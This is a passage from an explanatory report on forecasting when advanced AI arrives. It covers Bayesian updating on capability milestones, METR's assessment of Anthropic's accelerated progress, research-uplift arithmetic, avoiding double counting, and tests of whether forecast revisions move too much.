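| Nearly all cognitive work | 30% | 50% | 46% | 40% | 30% |
| Checkable work only | 40% | 40% | 49% | 80% | 64% |
| Stalls even on checkable work | 30% | 5% | 5% | 80% | 6% |

The mathematics results raise the first hypothesis from 30% to 46%. Almost all of that gain comes from the third hypothesis, because the likelihood ratio between the first two is only 50/40, or 1.25. The judgment results then bring the first hypothesis back to 30%. But the chance that AI will master checkable work has still risen from 70% to 94%, so a forecast for AC should move much more than a forecast for TED-AI.

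The result depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Someone who thought new mathematics required the same kind of judgment as any other creative work would have given the Navier–Stokes proof perhaps a 10% chance under the second hypothesis, not 40%. The likelihood ratio would then be 5, and the proof would be strong evidence of general capability. But that forecaster should also ask why the same generation of models couldn't design a useful evaluation, since they would have expected the models to be able to.

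### From superhuman AI research to TED-AI

If AI masters checkable work first, it may gain its other abilities by doing AI research. The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) reaches TED-AI by improving itself, with no separate obstacle to overcome. Tadepalli reports that the group's forecasters give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

The main argument on this side is that fast enough research can overcome obstacles. In Cotra's account, the acceleration could compound because better AI speeds up researchers, who then build better AI sooner, and a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's recent pace reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: capability (measured by the ECI) adds research labor, labor adds to total research effort, and effort adds capability.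 Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, but he has changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. He has moved strongly toward expecting AI research to be automated soon, but only moderately toward expecting an explosion in capabilities afterward.

Davidson's loop begins and ends with the ECI, so it could also run very fast without producing TED-AI. If the benchmarks behind the index mostly test checkable work, the ECI could rise even if AI made little progress on other work.

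Tadepalli doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027, partly because evidence about AI research doesn't cover the last step to superintelligence. He says people with long timelines usually argue that something outside AI research holds progress back, such as the time it takes to collect data in other fields. If a skill needs five rounds of training, and each round requires a six-month wait to see whether a business strategy or treatment plan worked, the process takes two and a half years, however quickly the AI researchers think. A related worry is that "fuzzy" tasks, where even experts disagree about what counts as success, provide too little feedback for training. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

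Someone who sides with the AI Futures Project can reply that human experts learn such skills from a few decades of experience, so a better learning algorithm should be able to learn them from existing records, and a SAR would be good at finding better learning algorithms. They can also reply that a SAR, by definition, matches the best human's judgment about which research to try, which is itself a fuzzy skill. If fuzzy tasks are a serious bottleneck, some of the delay should therefore come before SAR rather than after it.

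The second reply is good but incomplete, because AI research gives quicker feedback than most fields. A researcher can test many ideas within days and compare the results numerically. An AI might develop excellent judgment in AI research this way but still have no good way to learn diplomacy. The dispute therefore depends on whether judgment learned from fast feedback transfers to fields where feedback is slow, and neither the ECI nor the time horizon measures that.

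Forecasters need separate probabilities for reaching SAR and for then reaching TED-AI. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 from 40% to 70%. A forecaster who thinks TED-AI would then follow by the same date with 80% probability should raise their forecast for TED-AI from 32% to 56%. A forecaster who gives that second step 10% should go only from 4% to 7%, even if the two agree completely about the evidence.

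### A checklist for judging a result

Six questions help to estimate how much more likely a result is if general capability is near. A forecaster can answer most of them after the event, but the last requires a record from before it. Without one, people on both sides tend to remember having expected whatever happened. Here they are applied to the Navier–Stokes proof:

| Question | Stronger evidence of general capability | The Navier–Stokes proof |
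|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The same model improves at many unrelated kinds of work | One problem in one field |
| Novelty | Training data can't have contained the answer | Strong, because the problem was open |
| Reliability | The AI succeeds nearly every time, without people picking out its best attempts | Unclear, because one success doesn't show how often similar attempts fail |
| Cost | The AI costs no more than people who could do the same work | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or up to 100 years of continuous work by one agent |
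| Transfer | The skill carries over to work that developers didn't train for and computers can't check | Weak, because a computer can check proofs |
| Earlier predictions | Each side gave the result a clearly different probability | Weak, because it surprised both ESPAI's respondents and Todd, who expected faster progress than most |

Cost matters for ordinary work too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' coding agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day, while the definitions of HLMI and LEAP's AGI both limit cost. An expensive success can still be an early sign, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has usually fallen fast. But the forecaster has to add the time it will take to become affordable.

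## Updating a model when a capability milestone is reached

A milestone should change a model's dates only to the extent that it differs from what the model predicted. Suppose a model that extrapolates METR's time horizons predicts an 80% horizon of six hours by next March. If METR then measures six hours, the date for Automated Coder (AC) should hardly move, however much attention the result gets. The forecast's range may narrow slightly, because the measurement rules out futures in which the trend had stalled by then.

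When a forecast misses by a small amount, the update should also be small. The AI Digest forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI advised forecasters as a group not to update much on this. Between them, models had solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the shortfall may reflect uneven reliability or chance. People who expected HLMI before 2030 had tended to forecast higher scores, so some of them had more to correct.

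### Arrival and non-arrival

Take two hypotheses, fast progress with a probability of 30% and slow progress with 70%. A certain milestone had a 40% chance of arriving within the year if progress is fast and a 4% chance if it is slow. If it arrives,

3/7 × 0.40/0.04 = 30/7, which is a probability of 30/37, or 81%.

This large update depends heavily on the 4%. The forecaster has observed a report of the milestone, and reports can be wrong because the AI cheated, the answers leaked or the benchmark was noisy. Suppose such errors raise the chance of seeing the report under slow progress from 4% to 15%. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.7, and the probability of fast progress rises only to 53%. (The same errors would also raise the 40% slightly, to about 47%, which gives 57%.)

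The forecaster then has to translate this into a date. If the target has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 under fast progress and a 10% chance under slow progress, the overall forecast was 31% before the milestone and rises to 67% if the report is fully reliable, or to 47% if the 15% is right.

If the year passes without the milestone, the ratio is 0.60/0.96, and the probability of fast progress falls from 30% to 21%. At a constant monthly rate it would be 29% after one month and 25% after six. These steps are easy to ignore, but they have to balance the large jump that an arrival would cause. The milestone had a 14.8% chance of arriving overall, and

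14.8% × 81% + 85.2% × 21% = 30%,

which is where the forecaster began. Someone who updates on arrivals and ignores the quiet months will drift toward fast progress whatever AI does.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) treated a missed milestone as evidence. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that progress in 2025 might be very fast, which could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. But the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so the result was evidence against very fast progress but not for slow progress. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours early in 2026, so a forecaster who had ruled out very fast progress after GPT-5 would have overreacted.

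When milestones arrive late, forecasters can also use the delay to adjust a predicted date directly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further.

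### Refitting a trend

There are three common ways to put a surprise into a model. The simplest is to fit its trend again with the new observation included. Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026 (a coding uplift of 2x, 20x needed for AC, and a five-month doubling time for uplift minus one) gave May 2028 for AC. Suppose a reliable measurement in November had put uplift at 3x. The trend already predicted 2.5x for that month, so only the difference is a surprise. Its effect on the date depends on whether the old estimate of the level or of the growth rate was wrong:

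| Reading of the 3x measurement | Doubling time from now on | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift was already higher than 2x in August, and growth is as expected | 5 months | March 2028 |
| Both estimates were somewhat low | 4 months | December 2027 |
| Uplift really was 2x in August and has grown much faster since | 3 months | September 2027 |

One new data point can't show which of these readings is correct. A forecaster with a longer series should refit the model to all the data, which usually gives a date between the extremes.

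Of the other inputs, the estimate of uplift in August affects the forecast much more than the assumed uplift at AC. Lifland and colleagues report that uplift at AC is 32x in the median case of their full model. Using 32x instead of 20x delays the forecast date of AC by less than four months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value for uplift in August, and a trend that starts there doesn't reach 20x until spring 2030. Because the trend is exponential in uplift minus one, an error when uplift is close to 1x can shift the forecast by years.

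### Changing a parameter

Some observations affect a parameter that can't be read off a trend line. The clearest example is the threshold that represents the target capability. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revises both a trend and a threshold. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of new time-horizon data. He also lowered the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years of work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

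If the time horizon grows at a constant exponential rate from that spring's record of 1.5 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours, the shorter doubling time brings AC forward by 18 months and the lower threshold brings it forward by another six months. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, using a model in which the growth rate also changes over time.

Opus 4.6's measured horizon was one of the new data points in the refitted trend, and the model also contributed to the decision to lower the threshold. Using it for both is legitimate if the model was more useful than other models with the same horizon would have been. If it was impressive only because its horizon was long, the refitted trend already includes that, and lowering the threshold as well counts the same evidence twice.

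### Filtering simulated histories

A simulation offers a third option, which is to leave the model alone and keep only the runs that match the observation. Here are 1,000 invented histories, sorted by how much AI is speeding up AI progress in November 2026:

| Speed-up due to AI | Histories | Histories with Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.3x | 800 | 40 |
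| 1.3x to 1.6x | 160 | 64 |
| Above 1.6x | 40 | 32 |

Before any observation, the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 136 in 1,000, or about 14%. If the forecaster learns that the speed-up is 1.7x and keeps only the last row, the chance rises to 32 in 40, or 80%. This also updates the other parameters, because the remaining histories tend to have fast-improving AI researchers and few shortages.

Strict filtering applies Bayes' rule with a likelihood of 1 for matching histories and 0 for the rest, which is correct only if the measurement is exact. Suppose an evaluator would report about 1.7x half the time when the true value is in the last row, a quarter of the time when it is in the middle row, and 5% of the time when it is in the first. Weighting the histories by those chances leaves the equivalent of 20, 40 and 40 histories. SAR arrives by the end of 2027 in 34 of these 100, so the forecast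 is 34%, not 80%. Slow histories are so common that even rare measurement errors among them change the forecast substantially.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, forecasters had to decide how to treat a measurement of this kind. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. During the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work on capabilities, and the company was preparing to go public.

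Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. One member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

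Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and said it did so to avoid speeding up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it stated its main conclusions freely. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

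The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth before then:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, with other choices of method | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |

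At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR suggests the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's older scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports METR's warning that overfitting to benchmarks or an unusually slow historical rate could have inflated the estimate.

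The shape of the acceleration is also in dispute, which raises the same problem as the 3x measurement in the refitting example. Mowshowitz explains that, on the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change of pace. Unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, and they helped raise the estimate from about 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9x. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. A single jump brings all later dates forward by the same amount, whereas faster growth brings more distant dates forward by more.

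### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, according to EconoTimes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

One such factor, large-scale reinforcement learning, might explain most of the change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, points out that the growth rate of OpenAI's scores on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's scores show a similar speedup only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not advancing four times as fast as before.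 Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost from reinforcement learning, only later. That would also help explain the 1.4x figure, because the baseline for all developers includes a period after OpenAI's speedup.

METR's 80% figure concerns the current pace, so it is compatible with a different cause in 2025. If there was a single boost, AECI should still be rising at roughly its present 29 points a year in 2027, but it should be rising faster by then if AI is contributing more with each new model. Until then, the case for AI as the main cause rests largely on METR's reading of evidence that outsiders can't see.

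Forecasters also differed in how much of METR's result was new to them. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in a document accompanying its Opus 5.5 model. Anyone who accepted that estimate had less to learn from the report. Mowshowitz, who had already revised his views, made only minor changes.

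### From a 1.7x speed-up to a date for SAR

Lifland and colleagues used their figure of 1.7x for the speed-up due to AI alone, because the AI Futures Project's model simulates that kind of speed-up. METR's figures give about the same number, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74x. *AI 2027* reaches this level five months later, although in August the group had judged that the world was moving more slowly than the scenario.

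The forecasters' most aggressive August model forecast had given this milestone less than a 4% chance, but they kept the model unchanged and selected the histories that matched what had happened. In those histories, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

The date is this early partly because the surviving histories usually have AI with strong research taste. In the median one, AI had already matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. The model also lets further automation speed up the remaining work. When the forecasters added the requirement of a 1.2x speed-up in May, the dates became later. Going from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November means that AI's contribution to the speed-up grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. That is rapid, but histories selected on the November figure alone typically had even faster growth.

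The group also made simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model:

| Method | Date for SAR | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertain parameters | Assumes no further acceleration |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | Leaves out the speed-up from automation |
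| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate; July 2027 if automation began only in the past year | Depends on which assumption about past uplift is right |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may overstate uplift, while an exponential may be too slow |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion in capabilities |

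None of the five dates is clearly as early as February. Most of the methods draw on Anthropic's measurements or its employees' impressions, so their agreement on roughly 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources would be. The straight-line extrapolation is the most informative for a skeptic because it reaches SAR in 2027 without any feedback loop, though it does assume that the recent pace is real and will continue.

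### How much faster researchers would have to work

A doubled pace of progress also has implications for researchers, and forecasters can compare these implications with other evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked them out in three steps.

Cotra treats overall capability as the product of training compute and the gains from better algorithms. If training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. Let *f* be the share of normal growth that comes from algorithms, and *k* the factor by which algorithmic progress has to speed up. Then

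*fk* + (1 − *f*) = 2, so *k* = 1 + 1/*f*.

If *f* is between a half and two thirds, *k* is between 3 and 2.5, which matches Cotra's estimate. Cotra then uses a range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

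√(labor × experimental compute).

With experimental compute on its usual trend, labor has to increase by the square of 2x to 3x, which is 4x to 9x.

The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to supply more and more extra labor to maintain the new pace. Suppose, for illustration, that labor must become three times as productive each year to sustain the doubled pace. After half a year the requirement has grown by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, which raises 6x to about 10x. Cotra also arrives at roughly 10x, and calls it very uncertain. Here 10x means that each researcher gets ten working days for every calendar day. A tenfold larger staff would not be enough, because people in a large team get in one another's way. The 10x figure is close to the 12x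 in Anthropic's informal staff polls.

Because the calculation squares the speedup, the required gain in labor productivity is sensitive to the weights. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labor, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster requires labor to be only 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive.

Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires that overall progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation by AI be a plausible cause. If AI had to account for the whole doubling, 1.7x would fall a little short.

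### Experimental compute and Google DeepMind

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and, like Cotra, assumed that experimental compute stayed on trend. He now thinks this is very unlikely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

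The model he uses comes from Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In this model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress by 1.24x if AI's help stays the same. Cotra's formula gives a similar speedup of 1.21x to 1.28x. In her formula, doubling compute also halves the labor uplift needed to explain a given pace of progress.

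The next table applies Cotra's formula to several values of uplift, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. The 1.3x value is Tadepalli's conversion of the OpenAI survey. The 2.5x value is Kwa's (2026) central estimate from Anthropic's merged code. If the new code is as good as the old, every model he tried gave more than 2x from coding agents alone.

| Labor uplift | Experimental compute relative to trend | Overall pace of progress |
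|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1x | 1.07x to 1.09x |
| 2.5x | 1x | 1.3x to 1.4x |
| 2.5x | 2x | 1.6x to 1.8x |
| 10x | 1x | 2.1x to 2.4x |

The third row is close to METR's central estimate and well within its range, and its labor uplift is much easier to believe than 10x. In that case, AI's direct contribution to the pace would be about 1.3x to 1.4x rather than 1.7x. Tadepalli expects experimental compute and AI uplift to be about equally important.

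However, his argument partly works against him. If Anthropic gave researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, the extra progress is an indirect effect of AI. But the company has a limited amount of compute it can move from other uses to experiments, so this part of the acceleration should be more like a one-time jump than a lasting change of pace. The data needed to settle this are private.

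Tadepalli's other evidence comes from Google DeepMind. He had stopped counting it among the leading companies, almost entirely because he thought better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. The research firm SemiAnalysis had also argued that DeepMind was no longer one of them, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of computing power. DeepMind's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models then did very well on benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI assistance largely determined who makes progress, a company with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind.

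This is evidence, but probably not strong evidence, because DeepMind could have caught up by using ideas that others had already proved workable or by spending more on compute. Tadepalli accepts that a gap between the companies' unreleased models may remain. Suppose DeepMind had a 25% chance of catching up if AI is the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration and a 40% chance if it is not. A forecaster who was 80% sure that AI is the main cause should then lower that to 71%.

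### Filtering or repairing the model

When an observation falls in a model's most unlikely 4% of outcomes, the model may be right and the outcome unusual, or the model may be wrong. Filtering accounts only for the first possibility, because it selects from histories the model can produce. For example, if the simulation does not represent a sudden shift of compute toward experiments, no surviving history can contain one. In the surviving histories, the whole speed-up will then come from very capable AI researchers, who will go on to reach SAR within months.

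Bayes' rule also applies to the model itself. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident that the model's structure was sound. A sound model gave the observation a 3% chance, and the forecaster thinks it had a 20% chance if something important is missing. Then

80/20 × 3/20 = 0.6, which is a probability of 38%.

The forecaster should now put only 38% on the filtered result. If the filtered model gives SAR a 90% chance by the end of 2027, and the forecaster's rough estimate without the model is 40%, the combined forecast is

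0.38 × 90% + 0.62 × 40% = 59%.

Allowing for errors in METR's estimate would restore some confidence in the model. It would also weaken the filter, as in the 1,000 invented histories, which would make the filtered forecast less extreme.

A forecaster can test the filtered histories against known facts. If AI matched a median researcher's taste in September, it should have been doing some valuable research on its own by October. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In the November tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models also failed to design useful evaluations. A median researcher might fail at the same things, so neither finding is decisive, but histories that fit them deserve more weight. Even one additional observation can move the date, as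 the May figure shows.

Besides filtering, Lifland and colleagues looked for ways to fix the model, including new parameter values and changes to its structure. Five days after METR's report, they called this analysis highly preliminary and had no strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. Filtering was a reasonable stopgap, and they did not present the February median it produced as their own forecast.

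A repair is more likely to fix the cause of the error, but it is also easier to get wrong, because a modeler who knows the answer can nearly always find some adjustment that produces 1.7x. The repaired model should also reproduce the observations that the old one predicted well, and give sensible results for OpenAI and DeepMind, whose progress the modeler did not use to choose the repair. Adding experimental compute as a separate input would be a natural candidate for repairing the AI Futures model. The modeler should then write down what the repaired model predicts for the next few months of AECI, so that its next error will be easy to measure.

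## A complete update, and how to check a series of revisions

Suppose it is December, and a forecaster wants the probability that AI reaches some target by the end of 2030. The forecaster has three inputs, all invented:

- A model gives 30%, using data up to June.
- In September an AI reached a milestone. The forecaster judges that this was 2.5 times as likely if the target will arrive by 2030 as if it won't.
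- A survey of researchers gives 15%, but they answered in May.

### From three inputs to one probability

The forecaster first brings the model up to date:

3/7 × 2.5 = 1.07, which is a probability of 52%.

The survey's respondents hadn't seen the milestone either, so their forecast needs an adjustment too. They might react less strongly than the forecaster, for example because many of them think the milestone has little bearing on the target. Suppose they would have moved by a ratio of 1.5:

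15/85 × 1.5 = 0.265, which is a probability of 21%.

Earlier surveys can help estimate this ratio. If the same group had given 10% for the same date a year earlier, and a similar milestone had been reached in between, their odds would have risen by a factor of 1.6. Some of that rise would be due to other events, so 1.5 is a reasonable guess for the ratio.

Both forecasts now refer to December, and the forecaster can pool their log odds, with a weight of 0.7 on the model and 0.3 on the survey:

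0.7 × ln 1.07 + 0.3 × ln 0.265 = −0.35, which is odds of 0.70, or 41%.

The update is now complete. A forecaster who forgets that both inputs already include the milestone might apply it again:

0.70 × 2.5 = 1.76, which is a probability of 64%.

A forecaster who pools the forecasts one week and reads about the milestone in another can easily make this mistake. Pooling the old forecasts first is fine, as long as the milestone is counted only once. The model's 30% and the survey's 15% pool to 25%, and a ratio of 2.5 raises that to 45%. This is higher than 41% because pooling first assumes that the respondents would have moved by the full 2.5.

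### Which choice matters most

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| What changes | Range | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the milestone for the model | 1.5 to 4 | 33% to 49% |
| Model's probability before the milestone | 20% to 40% | 33% to 49% |
| Weight on the survey | 50% to 10% | 35% to 48% |
| Respondents' ratio for the milestone | 1 to 2.5 | 38% to 45% |

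Counting the milestone twice adds 23 points, more than any of these ranges covers.

The respondents' ratio matters least because the survey has only 30% of the weight. Doubling that ratio multiplies the final odds by 2^0.3, or about 1.2, while doubling the model's ratio multiplies them by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. The choice of weight matters because the model and the survey give very different probabilities. If the adjusted survey had also come to 52%, any weight would give 52%. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort on the model and on the milestone's likelihood ratio, especially the chance of seeing the milestone if the target is still far off.

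### A log of what each input contains

The simplest protection against double counting is a short log:

| Input | Latest evidence in it | What it already includes | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | June | Time horizons and revenue up to June, and a doubling time partly based on colleagues' opinions | The September milestone, at 2.5 |
| Survey | May | Papers and products that respondents had seen by May | The September milestone, at 1.5 |
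| Company report from November | September | The milestone, with a new explanation of how the AI reached it | Only the explanation |

The relevant date is that of the latest evidence, which can be much earlier than the publication date. Time passing without the target arriving is also evidence. If the model had given a 2% chance that the target would arrive between June and December, and it didn't, the model's 30% forecast falls to 28/98, or about 29%, before any other adjustment.

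The third column should include opinions as well as data. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to AI company researchers they respect, who kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. They didn't weight these predictions heavily, since many other researchers expect this automation to come later. Anyone who pools the group's forecast with a survey of company researchers counts some of those opinions twice.

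New reports often repeat old evidence. In late November, METR published a chart showing that OpenAI's models had improved sharply at predicting text around March. gw (2026) objected in *gw's Shortform* that public information could explain most of the jump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about that time, called Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and OpenAI was well known to have struggled to scale up its initial training runs before then. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely right. But a forecaster who had already shortened their timeline because of Spud should ask what the chart adds to the evidence they have already counted.

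Sometimes an outsider can't check for overlap, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

One observation can also affect a model in two places. A more useful AI is closer to automating research and also speeds up research in the meantime. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt expected faster progress for this reason. But he warned against counting the effect twice, because the existing forecast already assumed that progress would speed up as automation approached.

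The opposite mistake is to leave evidence out. Davidson points out that anyone who accepts that AI progress has sped up has to change their mind about something. If AI's help with research didn't cause the speedup, then a given amount of research must be producing more progress than expected, which also matters for what happens after AI automates research.

### When a survey is too old to adjust

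Adjusting a survey for one milestone is reasonable, but the uncertainty grows quickly with more. Suppose five milestones have arrived since the survey, and respondents would have multiplied their odds by between 1.2 and 1.8 for each. Together, the five would multiply the odds by between 2.5 and 19, so an original 15% could now be anything from 31% to 77%. The adjusted figure then depends much more on the forecaster's guesses than on the respondents' answers.

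ESPAI's latest answers date from late 2024, so giving them a small weight is better than working out an elaborate correction. Asking a random sample of the same people again would be better still. Because respondents' errors are correlated, even a small new survey would be nearly as precise as a large one, and it would remove most of the guesswork.

### Why revisions should be unpredictable

A careful log shows whether a forecaster handled one update correctly. A series of updates can reveal other mistakes, even when the right forecast is unknown.

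A forecaster's possible next revisions, weighted by their probabilities, should average to zero. Someone at 41% who expects to be at 50% after reading next month's survey already has a reason to be at 50%. The direction of a revision can still be predictable, as when a forecaster is waiting for a milestone and a likely small fall is balanced by an unlikely large rise.

The rule holds for the probability of a fixed event, such as "AC by the end of 2030", but not for median dates. If a target has a constant 6.7% chance of arriving each year, the median is always ten years away, so it moves a year later every year until the target arrives. Those revisions are predictable, but they don't indicate a mistake in the forecast.

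### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Two economists turned this rule into a test. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure how much a forecaster's probability *π* moves by adding up its squared changes:

movement = Σ (*πₜ₊₁* − *πₜ*)².

Uncertainty here is *π*(1 − *π*), where *π* is the forecast probability. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. Someone who keeps changing their forecast a lot without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes certain with very little movement is probably underreacting.

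The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(2*πₜ* − 1)(*πₜ* − *πₜ₊₁*).

The first factor is fixed before the revision, and the second is zero on average if the forecaster can't predict the revision, so the product is zero on average too.

The authors' example is the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which starts at 25%:

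| Result | Probability after each toss | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. But half of the paths have 1.7 times that movement and half have a third of it, even though every probability in the table is correct.

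That is why we can conclude little from one path. Suppose a forecaster's probability of AC by 2030 goes from 30% to 52%, then to 38%, then to 55%. The movement is 0.097, while uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.25. This could easily be a reasonable response to an eventful year, even though it looks like overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational forecaster starts at 50%, their total movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time. To reach that, the forecast would have to swing between 30% and 70% thirteen times. They think the true limit is lower, at about 1.31, which would still take nine swings.

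A single path can't prove underreaction. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of getting through the next 24 months without hitting some fatal obstacle. The obstacle has a 2.8% chance of appearing each month and would send the forecast to zero. Each month it doesn't appear, the forecast should rise by 1.5 to 3 points, reaching 100% after 24 months. A rational forecaster therefore has a 50% chance of making 24 small revisions in the same direction, with a total movement of only about 0.01.

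The test becomes useful with many forecasts. The paper's rule of thumb is a total movement of at least 3. A forecast that starts at 30% and runs until the answer is known has an expected movement of 0.21, so a forecaster would need about 15 of them. Since nobody can collect 15 resolved AGI forecasts, a forecaster can instead record monthly probabilities for benchmark scores, revenue and model releases over the coming year. If those forecasts move far too much, the same person's AGI forecasts probably do as well. Among more than three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events, those whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others.

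### How people usually go wrong

On average, those forecasters moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. Noise in the stated numbers can cause some excess movement. If a forecaster's stated probabilities vary randomly by five points around what they believe, each revision adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that such noise can make a perfectly rational agent look overreactive, both on this test and on a simpler one that checks whether high forecasts tend to fall and low ones to rise. But noise could explain the whole 20% only if it were implausibly large, with errors of nearly 25 points in either direction.

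People's errors also depend on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths about a question with two equally likely answers. People overreacted to likelihood ratios below 1.5 and underreacted to ratios above 2. On the paper's fitted curve, people treat a ratio of 10 as if it were about 5, and 1.1 as if it were 1.16. Small overreactions compound over many pieces of news. Ten pieces with a ratio of 1.1 should multiply the odds by 2.6, but someone who treated each ratio as 1.16 would multiply them by 4.4.

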